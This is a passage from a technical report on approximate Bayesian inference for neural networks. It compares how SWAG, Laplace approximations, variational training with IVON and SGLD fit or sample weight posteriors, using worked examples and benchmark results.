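Later work gives the covariance in several other forms. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) takes deviations from the mean of the last K snapshots. *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (2025) halves only the diagonal matrix. The Lightning UQ Box tutorial *Stochastic Weight Averaging* divides the low-rank matrix by the number of snapshots instead of that number minus one. *Assessments of epistemic uncertainty using Gaussian stochastic weight averaging for fluid-flow regression* (Morimoto, Fukami and colleagues, 2021)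 reduces the low-rank matrix to a single variance per weight, which removes all correlations between weights. The table applies each form to the same three snapshots.

| Covariance | Variance of weight 1 | Variance of weight 2 | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sample covariance | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| SWAG as published in 2019 | 2.58 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Deviations from the mean of the last K | 3.33 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
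| Only the diagonal matrix halved | 3.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Low-rank matrix divided by 3 | 2.17 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| One variance per weight | 3.33 | 0.83 | 0 |

The choice of mean matters more when the weights are still drifting. Suppose one weight moves by 1 unit per snapshot through 140 snapshots, and K is 20. The variance of the snapshots is 1,645. The published method gives this weight a variance of about 3,030, because the recent snapshots all lie far from the running mean, on the same side. Using deviations from the mean of the last 20 snapshots instead gives about 830. Such drift is plausible in the nearly flat directions, where Ignashin and colleagues found that the variance of SGD kept growing throughout the run.

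### Drawing a network

To draw a network, SWAG adds two random terms to the mean:

θ̃ = θ_SWA + (1/√2) Σ_diag^½ z₁ + (1/√(2(K − 1))) D̂ z₂.

The vector z₁ contains d independent standard normal numbers, one per weight, and z₂ contains K. The z₁ term moves each weight separately, by an amount proportional to that weight's standard deviation. The z₂ term adds a random combination of the stored deviations, so it moves all the weights together. Because z₁ and z₂ are independent, the covariances of the two terms add up to ½(Σ_diag + Σ_low-rank).

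In the worked example, suppose z₁ = (0.5, −1) and z₂ = (0.3, 1, −0.5). The diagonal term is (0.58, −0.58). The combination D̂z₂ is 0.3 × (0, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) − 0.5 × (2, 0) = (0, 1). Multiplying this by 1/√4 gives (0, 0.5). The sampled network has weights (2.58, 0.92).

At prediction time, batch normalization layers rescale their inputs with a stored mean and standard deviation, which were computed during training for a different set of weights. If the network uses batch normalization, SWAG therefore passes training data through each sampled network to recompute these statistics. Maddox and colleagues compared predictions with and without this step for two independently trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-100 and found that it lowered the log loss significantly. SWA needs this step only once, for its single averaged network.

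The procedure repeats these steps S times to form the model average.

### Memory and time

SWAG stores K + 2 vectors, each the same size as the network: the mean, the mean of squares and K deviations. For a 45-megabyte ResNet-18 with K = 20, these 22 vectors take up about 1 gigabyte. They can stay in CPU memory rather than on the GPU, since the algorithm updates them only when it takes a snapshot.

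Building the Gaussian takes little computation beyond the SGD run, and drawing a network takes on the order of Kd operations. Using the sampled networks takes more, since each of the S networks needs its own batch-normalization refresh and its own forward pass for every prediction. If each refresh uses the whole training set, 30 samples require 30 forward passes through it. On ImageNet, Maddox and colleagues used a random 10% of the training images for each sample, which reduces the total to the equivalent of three passes.

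SWAG therefore takes less time to train than a deep ensemble but uses more storage than a small one. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reports a case in which SWAG stored 208.37 million numbers, while the paper's low-rank approximation to the posterior stored 1.47 million. In another comparison in the paper, SWAG used 3.6 times as much storage as a deep ensemble.

Applying SWAG to fewer weights reduces all these requirements. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) fits it only to a small square matrix of trainable weights in each layer of a fine-tuned model, so K + 2 copies take up little space.

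### Settings

The learning rate sets the width of the Gaussian, and users tune it on validation data. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues found that SWA usually worked best with a learning rate between the highest and lowest in the ordinary schedule. They used 0.05 for the PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100 and 0.01 for most of their other CIFAR networks. Maddox and colleagues used 0.001 on ImageNet.

Most users take one snapshot per epoch. Epochs are much longer on ImageNet, so Maddox and colleagues took four snapshots in each. When fine-tuning on little data, *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026) takes snapshots more often and begins collecting them soon after the validation loss stops improving, to gather enough variety in a short run. Closely spaced snapshots resemble each other, so they add less information about the spread than the same number of independent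 snapshots would.

All the 2019 image experiments use rank K = 20. To test this choice, Maddox and colleagues trained a PreResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 and compared K = 20 with a rank that grew to 140. With thirty samples, both versions matched the accuracy of SWA. This is weak evidence about the covariance, because SWA reaches that accuracy without a covariance. Removing the low-rank matrix is a better test. This made the log loss worse in seven of their eight comparisons on CIFAR and ImageNet, so the 20 directions contribute something.

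The experiments used S = 30 samples. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, about three samples were enough to match SWA's log loss, and about 30 gave stable accuracy.

A user can also change the width of the Gaussian without retraining by changing the factor of one half. On the same Wide ResNet, factors of 0.25 and 0.5 gave the lowest log loss. Double counting explains the 0.5 but not why 0.25 did about as well, so in practice the factor is another setting to tune. *Bayesian Generative Adversarial Networks via Gaussian Approximation for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2026), which samples the weights of networks that generate artificial data tables, treats the factor as a free constant.

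### The results of 2019

Maddox and colleagues trained three image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs and took one snapshot per epoch after epoch 160. They repeated each experiment three times, and the table gives the mean test log loss. The column "snapshots averaged" is an ensemble of the SGD snapshots, without a Gaussian. Temperature scaling divides the output scores by one constant, which was tuned on validation images.

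| Data and network | SGD | SWA | SWA with temperature scaling | Snapshots averaged | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.329 | 0.262 | 0.248 | 0.188 | 0.202 |
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-164 | 0.181 | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.131 | 0.123 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.129 | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.186 | 0.112 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 1.731 | 1.278 | 1.039 | 0.898 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-164 | 0.947 | 0.737 | 0.677 | 0.784 | 0.660 |
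| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 0.796 | 0.668 | 0.613 | 0.766 | 0.608 |

SWAG had a lower log loss than ordinary SGD in all six rows, but much of the improvement came from its center, the SWA solution. On CIFAR-100, SWA alone accounts for 58% to 73% of the drop from SGD to SWAG. Sampling around the center left accuracy within half a percentage point of SWA's, so it mostly improved the probabilities rather than the chosen labels. On CIFAR-10, the Wide ResNet did slightly worse with sampling than without.

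Sampling from SWAG's Gaussian sometimes gives better predictions than averaging the predictions of the snapshots used to fit it. SWAG did better with the two larger networks, by a wide margin in three of four cases, but averaging the snapshots' predictions did better with VGG-16 on both datasets.

On ImageNet, Maddox and colleagues trained already trained networks for 10 more epochs at a constant learning rate, collecting 40 snapshots. The log loss of a DenseNet-161 fell from 0.909 to 0.866 with SWA and 0.830 with SWAG. For a ResNet-152, it fell from 0.872 to 0.868 with SWA and 0.821 with SWAG. SWA with temperature scaling came very close to SWAG, at 0.836 and 0.823, and had a lower calibration error on both networks. On data like the training set, tuning a single temperature thus gave almost the same benefit as sampling 30 networks.

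Temperature scaling did much worse when the images changed. Maddox and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on STL-10, a dataset with similar classes but different pictures. The log loss of VGG-16 was 1.40 with SWA, 1.41 after temperature scaling and 1.14 with SWAG, and SWAG also had the lowest log loss with the other two networks. SWAG's calibration error was still above 10% on all three. STL-10 contains monkeys, which CIFAR-10 lacks, and the accuracy figures include those images. If the log loss includes them too, part of SWAG's advantage comes from being less confident on images the networks could not label correctly.

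They also tested language models built from LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network. After 500 epochs of ordinary training, they ran 100 more to build the Gaussian, updating the mean after every minibatch and using a rank of 10. The scores are perplexities (the exponential of the average log loss per word), so lower is better. The baseline, NT-ASGD, is a training method that starts averaging weights much earlier.

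| Method | Penn Treebank, test | WikiText-2, test |
|---|---|---|
| NT-ASGD | 58.8 | 65.6 |
| SWA | 56.7 | 65.0 |
| SWAG | 56.26 | 64.1 |

Sampling with SWAG lowered log loss slightly on both Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. On Penn Treebank, going from SWA to SWAG lowered it by 0.008 nats per word, compared with 0.036 for going from NT-ASGD to SWA. On WikiText-2, the reductions were 0.014 and 0.009, respectively.

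### Tests and uses since 2025

Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, separated the effect of sampling from that of the averaged center by building SWA and SWAG from the same 200 snapshots. SWAG used a rank of 100 and 30 samples. The researchers trained two networks to identify sleep stages from rodents' brain and muscle signals, and collected the snapshots over only about six passes through the training data. They ran each experiment with five random seeds and tested on mice like those in training and on five groups that differed in laboratory, genotype or species.

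| Test data and network | Ordinary training | SWA | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar mice, U-Sleep | 0.186 | 0.141 | 0.138 |
| Similar mice, CNN-GRU | 0.161 | 0.135 | 0.137 |
| Shifted groups, U-Sleep | 0.481 | 0.435 | 0.376 |
| Shifted groups, CNN-GRU | 0.423 | 0.396 | 0.361 |

These are log losses. Sampling made almost no difference on similar mice but helped on the shifted groups, the same pattern as on STL-10. The uncertainty intervals on the shifted groups overlap, and each group has only 4 to 28 recordings. SWAG still had a better average than SWA on every score for both networks.

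The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) says SWAG is well calibrated on familiar data, but that using a Gaussian in one basin limits its ability to detect unfamiliar inputs. The sleep results do not support the second claim. Sørensen and colleagues scored how well each method's uncertainty separated the shifted recordings from the familiar ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SWAG scored 0.82 and 0.83 on the two networks, and deep ensembles scored 0.81 on both. But SWA alone scored 0.80 and 0.84, so the sampling contributed little. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, by contrast, SWAG scored 0.634 on one such test and the paper's own method scored 0.802.

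SWAG is less reliable with very little data. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) ran it on 50 random training sets of each size and counted a run as failed if the loss became undefined or the run produced fewer than two snapshots. With 30 training examples, 58% to 88% of runs succeeded, depending on the dataset, compared with at least 94% with 200 examples. Gradients from a small dataset give a weak, noisy signal, so SGD wanders instead of staying near a minimum, which inflates the variance of the fitted Gaussian. The paper's main results for SWAG include only the successful runs, so they somewhat overstate how well the method works in practice.

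Much of SWAG's recent use is in scientific models that need an error estimate without repeated training. *Uncertainty-aware neural emulation reveals climate-resilient maize traits at scale* (2026) takes a network that imitates a crop simulator, fine-tunes it for 40 epochs, saves 40 snapshots and draws 30 networks. It then filters the predictions by their uncertainty. In a search for drug-like molecules, *Target-Aware Bandit Allocation for Scalable Surrogate Optimization in Chemical Space* (2026) compared SWAG with a Laplace approximation and with random dropout of network units. The Laplace approximation found the best candidates most consistently.

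The Gaussian can also serve as a prior for a new task. A method described in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (2025) fits SWAG to a network trained on a large source dataset and uses the result as the prior when training on a smaller one. This requires the inverse and determinant of the covariance, which would be impossible to compute directly for a large network. The low-rank form makes both cheap. Let A = ½Σ_diag and U = D̂/√(2(K − 1)), so that the covariance is A + UUᵀ. Then

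(A + UUᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − A⁻¹U (I + UᵀA⁻¹U)⁻¹ UᵀA⁻¹

and

log |A + UUᵀ| = log |I + UᵀA⁻¹U| + log |A|.

A is diagonal and I + UᵀA⁻¹U is K by K, so when K = 20 the only non-diagonal matrix to invert is 20 by 20. A has an inverse only if every weight has a positive variance in Σ_diag.

Chew, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Pseudo Posterior Mechanism for Differentially Private Machine Learning*, use a single draw instead of an average because they wanted to release a text classifier without exposing its training records. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the released result, and earlier theory shows that one draw from a suitably weighted posterior can satisfy it. Chew and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 5,346 workplace injury reports, reduced the influence of the records at greatest risk of exposure, fitted SWAG over 20 epochs and released one sampled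 network. Its weighted F1 score, an average of per-class accuracy measures, was 0.75, compared with 0.76 for a model without privacy protection. The standard method, which adds noise to the gradients, scored 0.08 at a similar privacy level, though the two guarantees differ in strength.

The theory behind the guarantee assumes that the network is drawn from the weighted posterior, but the released network is sampled from a Gaussian fitted to an SGD run. Chew and colleagues justify the substitution by noting that posteriors tend to become Gaussian when there are far more data points than weights. They acknowledge that a single Gaussian may be hard to defend for large language models, which have far more weights than data points.

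## What one Gaussian captures of the posterior, and how Laplace and variational fits differ

SWAG takes the widths of its Gaussian from the movement of SGD, so it can resemble the posterior only if SGD moved further in the directions where the posterior is wider. Maddox and colleagues checked this on trained networks and found good agreement in the few directions that SGD had explored. The Laplace approximation and variational training also fit one Gaussian but take its widths from the curvature of the loss.

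### Loss along the widest SWAG directions

Maddox and colleagues took a PreResNet-164 trained on CIFAR-100 and computed the top eigenvectors of its SWAG covariance, which are the directions in which the Gaussian is widest. Starting from the SWA solution, they moved the weights a distance t along each eigenvector v and recorded the training loss, including weight decay:

φ(t) = L(θ_SWA + t v/‖v‖).

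The valley in the loss was wider along eigenvectors with more SWAG variance. The loss contours also lined up well with the Gaussian in two planes, one through the first and second eigenvectors and one through the third and fourth. Plots for VGG-16 and CIFAR-10 were similar.

SWAG-Diagonal, the version without the low-rank matrix, had almost no variance along these eigenvectors. Suppose a network has 10 million weights, each with a standard deviation of 0.001 across 140 snapshots, so that the variances add up to 10. The snapshots span at most 139 directions around their mean, so the variance along those directions averages at least 0.07. A diagonal Gaussian spreads the same total over all 10 million directions, so its variance is only about 10⁻⁶ along a direction that involves all the weights equally.

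The same arithmetic explains why Maddox and colleagues expect SWAG to underestimate the variance along a random direction, which is almost perpendicular to everything SGD explored. In the example, SWAG's standard deviation along such a direction is about 0.001. If the data do not constrain a direction at all, the posterior has the same standard deviation as the prior, which is 0.45 for the prior variance of 1/5 that Izmailov and colleagues used.

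The test also favors agreement, because SGD can travel far along a direction only if the loss stays low there, so a large SWAG variance should go with a wide valley. The reverse need not hold, since Kühn and Rosenow found that SGD barely moves along some very flat directions. The plots compare only relative widths. The posterior density is proportional to exp(−N L), so with 50,000 images a rise of 0.001 in the average loss divides the density by e⁵⁰. The posterior density can therefore fall steeply across a valley that looks flat on a plot of the average loss.

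Subspace inference, which Maddox and colleagues mention as a promising extension, works only within the explored directions. It writes the weights as θ = θ_SWA + Pz, where θ_SWA is a fixed center and the columns of P are a few fixed directions, and looks for the posterior over the short vector z. Because z has few entries, ordinary samplers become practical and the distribution need not be Gaussian. However, the weights have no variance outside the subspace. Maddox and colleagues cite evidence that SGD moves mainly along the sharpest directions of the loss, where predictions change fastest, which would make the omitted directions less important.

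### Samples far from the center

In the example with 10 million weights of standard deviation 0.001, a draw from the diagonal Gaussian lies about √10⁷ × 0.001 = 3.2 from the mean. This distance varies by only about 0.0007 from one draw to the next, and two draws lie about 4.5 apart.

SWAG's low-rank term makes the distance from the mean vary more between draws, because the term depends on only 20 random numbers. If its 20 directions have equal variance, typical draws lie between 2.9 and 3.4 from the mean. The diagonal term alone contributes 2.2, so SWAG almost never draws a network close to the mean, which is the SWA solution.

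A good network at the center of the Gaussian doesn't guarantee good samples. If the loss is quadratic with Hessian A and the Gaussian has covariance Σ, the average loss of the samples exceeds the loss at the center by ½ tr(AΣ), so each direction adds half its curvature times its variance. SWAG's snapshots provide evidence about the loss only for movements that SGD made. The independent noise on each weight, which accounts for half of the squared distance from the center, moves the network to weights that training never visited.

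### A curved valley

A network with two weights shows what goes wrong when the valley bends. Its output is w₁w₂x, and the weights that fit the data exactly lie on the curve w₁w₂ = 1, which includes (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2). At x = 1 with a loss of ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the Hessian at (1, 1) has eigenvalues 2 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which one weight grows as the other shrinks by the same amount.

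Moving 1 unit from (1, 1) in that direction leads to (1.71, 0.29), where the product is 0.5. The output has halved, even though the curvature in that direction was zero at the starting point. The valley floor curves, passing through (1.71, 0.59) instead. A Gaussian is symmetric about straight axes, so it either covers only a short stretch of the valley or puts probability mass on its sides.

The Gaussian's center is also wrong. The mean of the three solutions above is (1.17, 1.17), whose product is 1.36 instead of 1. The error is much smaller when the snapshots lie close together. The mean of (0.9, 1.11), (1, 1) and (1.11, 0.9) gives a product that is off by less than 1%.

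### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from the MAP solution, where the gradient of U is zero. Near that point

U(θ) ≈ U(θ_MAP) + ½ (θ − θ_MAP)ᵀ H (θ − θ_MAP),

where H is the Hessian of U. This gives a Gaussian centered on the MAP solution with covariance H⁻¹, the same as A⁻¹/N in the analysis of SGD. David MacKay brought the method to neural networks in 1992. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, argue that it deserves wider use because anyone can apply it to a network that is already trained.

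Because a trained network's Hessian usually has some negative eigenvalues, most implementations replace the data's part of it with the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix,

G = Σₙ J(xₙ)ᵀ Λ(xₙ) J(xₙ).

Here J(x) contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, and Λ(x) contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. For the usual losses, G has no negative eigenvalues. A Gaussian prior with variance α² adds 1/α² to every eigenvalue, so the covariance (G + I/α²)⁻¹ always exists.

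G is as large as the full covariance matrix, so it needs a further approximation. The Kronecker-factored version keeps one block per layer and ignores correlations between layers. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, so its block has 6.9 × 10¹⁰ entries. The method approximates the block with a Kronecker product of two 512 × 512 matrices, one for the inputs and one for the outputs, which together have about 524,000 entries. Daxberger and colleagues found that a purely diagonal approximation did significantly worse.

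The last-layer version fixes all earlier weights at their trained values. Most practical Laplace methods do this, according to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. A final layer with 512 inputs and 10 classes has 5,120 weights, so its full covariance takes about 100 megabytes. Daxberger and colleagues found that the last-layer version usually predicts better than a Laplace fit to all the weights and takes less compute. Each prediction needs one pass through the network, since the samples differ only in the last layer, and there are no batch-normalization statistics to recompute. Daxberger and colleagues measured almost no extra time over a single network, whereas SWAG nearly doubled the training time and made predictions more than ten times slower with 30 samples.

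The user has to choose the prior variance, often after training, and can do so using validation data, as with SWAG's learning rate. Laplace also gives an estimate of p(D), the constant in Bayes' rule, so the user can instead choose the variance that maximizes this estimate, without holding out any data. In practice, software can limit the choice of prior. For example, *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) had to restrict its Laplace experiments to priors whose curvature the software could compute.

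The default Laplace fit takes little compute, but it was hardly better than the MAP solution at separating CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones, even though it lowered the average confidence on the unfamiliar images from 76% to 69%. Daxberger and colleagues scored how well each method's confidence separated the two groups, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The Laplace fit scored 92.2, the MAP solution 92.1, SWAG 91.3 and a deep ensemble 94.0.

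### Prediction with a linearized network

Sampling from a Laplace fit to all the weights can fail badly. In *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, fitted a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation, and used the same Gaussian to make predictions in two ways.

| Prediction | Accuracy | Log loss |
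|---|---|---|
| MAP solution | 80.9% | 0.605 |
| Average over sampled networks | 21.7% | 2.114 |
| Average over a linearized network | 81.4% | 0.601 |

Guessing all ten classes with equal probability gives a log loss of 2.303, so the sampled networks were little better than guessing. The linearized network replaces the output with its first-order expansion around the MAP solution:

f_lin(x, θ) = f(x, θ_MAP) + J(x)(θ − θ_MAP).

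The linearized network is linear in the weights but can still be a complicated function of the input x. For example, linearizing the network w₁w₂x at w₁ = w₂ = 1 gives (w₁ + w₂ − 1)x. Changing the weights to 1 + d and 1 − d leaves the linearized output at x, while the real network's output becomes (1 − d²)x.

Immer and colleagues explain that G is the exact Hessian of the linearized network. A Laplace fit that uses G therefore describes the posterior of that network, and predictions should come from it too, even though linearizing adds a second approximation. They illustrate this with a two-weight classifier that must learn a step from 0 to 1. HMC samples from the true posterior all give a rising step, but the Gaussian extends to negative slopes, where the original network predicts the classes in reverse. The linearized network extends the behavior around the MAP solution, so its predictions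 stay sensible.

Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, trace the underfitting to weight directions in which G is zero. The rank of G is at most the number of training examples times the number of outputs. For a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights and 50,000 training images in ten classes, that limit is 500,000, so G is zero in at least 95% of the directions. The Laplace Gaussian keeps the full prior variance in these directions. Moving along them leaves the linearized network's training predictions unchanged but changes the real network's. Consistent with this account, the underfitting eased when Roy and colleagues added training data, which raises the rank of G. But more data also narrows the Gaussian in the other directions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

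A linearized network has Gaussian outputs with mean f(x, θ_MAP) and covariance J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ, so its predictions require no weight samples, only J(x), which has one row of derivatives per class. For networks with normalization layers, *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022) shows that a well-defined prediction also requires refitting the linear model's weights together with the prior variance.

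In the table, linearized prediction mostly repairs the Laplace approximation's poor predictions. Compared with the MAP solution, it lowered the log loss by only 0.004 and raised calibration error from 6.6% to 8.4%. An older remedy, which shrinks the covariance and then samples real networks, reached a log loss of 0.588 on the same task. Linearized prediction also averages over linear functions around one network, so it lacks the different networks that SWAG provides.

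### Variational training

Variational training learns the Gaussian during training. It chooses a distribution q over the weights that minimizes

N × E_q[average training loss] + KL(q ‖ prior).

The first term is small when weights sampled from the Gaussian fit the data, and the second grows as the Gaussian differs more from the prior. When the loss is a negative log-likelihood, minimizing the sum is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from q to the posterior. Nearly all versions for large networks use a diagonal covariance, with one mean and one variance per weight.

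Early versions were hard to train beyond moderate sizes. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, introduced an optimizer, IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), that costs about as much as Adam, the usual optimizer for large models. In each step it

1. draws weights θ from the current Gaussian, with mean m and standard deviations σ;
2. computes the minibatch gradient ĝ at θ;
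3. estimates the curvature for each weight as ĝ(θ − m)/σ² and adds this to a running average h, with a correction that keeps h positive;
4. updates m with a gradient step divided by h + δ, where δ is the weight decay;
5. sets σ = 1/√(N(h + δ)).

Step 3 needs no second derivatives. For a single weight with loss ½aθ², the gradient is aθ, and with θ = m + σz the estimate becomes amz/σ + az². Its average over the random number z is a, the curvature of the loss. In general, the estimate gives the average curvature over the region the Gaussian covers, whereas the Laplace fit uses the curvature at one point.

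Suppose the two-weight network sees 100 training examples, all with x = 1 and target 1, and that the noise and the prior both have variance 1. For the exact posterior, the table covers only the half where both weights are positive.

| Distribution | Standard deviation of each weight | Average output at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| Laplace with G, real network | 0.71 | 0.49 |
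| Laplace with G, linearized network | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Variational, diagonal | 0.10 | 0.98 |

The Laplace approximation has the prior's full width along a direction that is flat at the MAP solution, so its samples leave the low-loss valley. The variational objective penalizes samples with high loss. Because the variational Gaussian has no correlations between weights, it cannot stretch along the valley and shrinks until it fits across it. It predicts well but understates the uncertainty in the weights by a factor of about five.

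Shen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with IVON and averaged the predictions of 64 networks sampled from its posterior. This gave a log loss of 0.912, compared with 1.083 for SGD. The network at IVON's mean had a log loss of 1.284, worse than SGD, so the whole gain came from sampling. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the mean network already had a lower log loss than SGD (0.884 against 0.917), and sampling lowered it to 0.869. They also used IVON to train a GPT-2 with 773 million weights from scratch, which reached a perplexity of 12.6, compared with 13.0 for a standard optimizer.

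### Equal functions with unequal probability

Rescaling the weights can leave a network's function unchanged, as swapping hidden units does. In a network w₁ReLU(w₂x), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, doubling w₁ and halving w₂ does not change the output. Yet a Gaussian centered on (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each weight has a density about 10²⁷ times lower at (2, 0.5) than at (1, 1).

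Roy and colleagues regard this as a basic flaw, since the true posterior should give a function the same density however the weights express it. That claim is too strong for a posterior over weights with a Gaussian prior. The two settings fit the data equally well, but the prior favors the one with the smaller norm. With a prior variance of 1, the exact density at (2, 0.5) is about a third of that at (1, 1). A weaker form of the objection still holds, because a factor of three is far smaller than 10²⁷.

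The model average depends only on each function's total probability, so missing some equivalent weight settings would do no harm if the Gaussian missed the same share for every function. But the answer can depend on which setting training found. With one training example at x = 1 and noise and prior variance 1, linearized Laplace gives the output a variance of 0.67 around (1, 1) and 0.81 around (2, 0.5), although both settings give the same function. Weight decay limits this by pushing training toward the balanced setting. Linearization removes the problem only for infinitesimal changes of the weights.

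Roy and colleagues propose a random walk that recomputes G after every small step, so its path can bend with the valley. Linearized Laplace corresponds to a single step. The walk improved the fit in their experiments, but co-author Søren Hauberg told a PhD school at the Technical University of Denmark in August 2026 that it took too much computation to be worth using. He presented a faster method that draws a Gaussian sample and keeps only the part that leaves the training predictions unchanged. It scaled to an image classifier with 28 million weights and improved the detection of unfamiliar images without hurting accuracy on familiar ones. Even so, he said his group did not currently recommend its own methods.

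### Costs and results for single solutions

The three kinds of Gaussian differ in what sets their widths and in when the user pays for them.

| | SWAG | Laplace | IVON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the widths | Spread of SGD snapshots | Curvature at the MAP solution, plus the prior | Curvature averaged over the Gaussian, plus the prior |
| Correlations between weights | Along the last K deviations | Within a layer, or in the last layer only | None |
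| When the fit happens | Extra epochs after training | A pass over the data after training | Throughout training |
| Storage | K + 2 copies of the network | One copy plus the curvature matrices | Two copies |
| Prediction with S samples | S full passes | One pass for the last-layer version | S full passes |

*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* compares all three on the same tasks. It trains each network 30 times from different starts and uses 200 samples for each prediction. The table gives the mean test log loss for fits around a single solution, and this report covers fits around several solutions later.

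| Data and network | MAP | SWA | SWAG | Last-layer Laplace | IVON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small Wide ResNet | 0.222 | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.208 | 0.179 |
| CIFAR-10, large Wide ResNet | 0.215 | 0.191 | 0.146 | 0.187 | 0.225 |
| CIFAR-100, small Wide ResNet | 1.022 | 1.002 | 0.960 | 0.997 | 0.953 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of sentences), small BERT | 0.412 | 0.486 | 0.401 | 0.412 | 0.578 |

SWAG beat last-layer Laplace in every row, and also on a fifth task, predicting the energy of molecules. IVON was slightly ahead of SWAG with the small image networks, but it was worse than ordinary training in the other two rows and never reached a meaningful solution on the molecules. The researchers mostly used IVON's recommended settings and suspect that more tuning would help, but each trial requires training from scratch.

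SWAG's lead also came from tuning. Each small image network took 100 epochs to train, and tuning SWAG on it took 2,100 epochs, 100 at each of 21 learning rates. Laplace was tuned by trying 21 prior variances on the trained network, with no further training.

On the image tasks, about two-thirds of SWAG's improvement over the MAP solution came on top of what SWA achieved, though SWA alone supplied most of the improvement in the 2019 experiments on CIFAR-100. In the 2019 experiments, SWAG also had lower log loss than a Kronecker-factored Laplace fit with sampled networks on all six combinations of network and dataset. But the Laplace fit was centered on the ordinary SGD solution, and SWAG on the better SWA solution. Relative to each method's own center, sampling helped Laplace more than SWAG in five of the six cases. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, it lowered the log loss by 0.54 for Laplace and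 0.33 for SWAG. Much of SWAG's lead in 2019 therefore came from its center, though this doesn't make Laplace the better Gaussian, since a worse starting point leaves more room to improve.

The 2025 comparison also tested whether the Gaussian shape itself limited the last-layer Laplace fit. It refined the fit with a normalizing flow, a learned transformation that bends a Gaussian into other shapes. The log loss fell from 0.208 to 0.199 with the small network on CIFAR-10, hardly changed on CIFAR-100 and rose slightly with the large network. In the last layer, at least, a more flexible shape helped less than varying all the weights did in SWAG.

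## Langevin and Hamiltonian samplers that use minibatches

SWAG, Laplace and variational training all approximate the posterior around a solution with a Gaussian, whereas a Markov chain sampler does not assume any shape. It moves the weights in random steps, each depending only on the current position. The steps are designed so that the posterior is the chain's stationary distribution, which means that over a long run the chain spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The user discards the early part of the run, called burn-in, and keeps snapshots from the rest as samples.

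### Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics

The Langevin diffusion, dθ = −∇U(θ) dt + √2 dW, is a continuous random motion whose stationary distribution is the posterior. A computer can only follow it in separate steps, and each exact step needs the gradient over the whole dataset. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, replaced that gradient with a minibatch estimate. Their sampler, SGLD, repeats the update

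θ ← θ − α ∇Ũ(θ) + √(2α) z,

where α is the learning rate and z contains one independent standard normal number per weight. For a minibatch of n examples out of N,

∇Ũ(θ) = −(N/n) Σᵢ ∇log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) − ∇log p(θ).

The factor N/n scales the minibatch up to the size of the full dataset, so that the data and the prior keep their correct relative weight. *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) inverts this factor in its formula. With 50,000 images and batches of 100, the inverted factor is 0.002 instead of 500. A sampler that used 0.002 would give the whole training set about as much influence as a fifth of one image, and would sample from a distribution close to the prior.

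Because U is N times the average training loss, a learning rate of α corresponds to Nα in ordinary training. With 50,000 training images, an ordinary rate of 0.1 corresponds to α = 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the noise added to each weight at each step has a standard deviation of 0.002. Welling and Teh write the gradient step as ε/2 and the noise variance as ε, which is the same update with α = ε/2.

### The bias at a fixed learning rate

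Suppose a model has one weight and its posterior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Then U(θ) = θ²/2 and the exact gradient is θ. Let the minibatch gradient be θ + ξ, where ξ is a random error with mean 0 and variance v. One SGLD update gives

θ′ = (1 − α)θ − αξ + √(2α) z.

The three terms are independent, so their variances add. In the stationary distribution, θ and θ′ have the same variance s, so

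s = (1 − α)² s + α²v + 2α.

Solving for s gives

s = (2 + αv) / (2 − α).

The posterior variance is 1. With α = 0.1 and exact gradients (v = 0), the sampler's variance is 1.05, and the error comes only from taking finite steps. Raising v to 20 increases the variance to 2.11. Keeping v = 20 and lowering α to 0.01 reduces it to 1.11.

The smaller rate also slows the chain. Successive positions have a correlation of 1 − α, so for estimating the mean, (2 − α)/α steps give as much information as one independent sample. That is 19 steps at α = 0.1 and 199 at α = 0.01.

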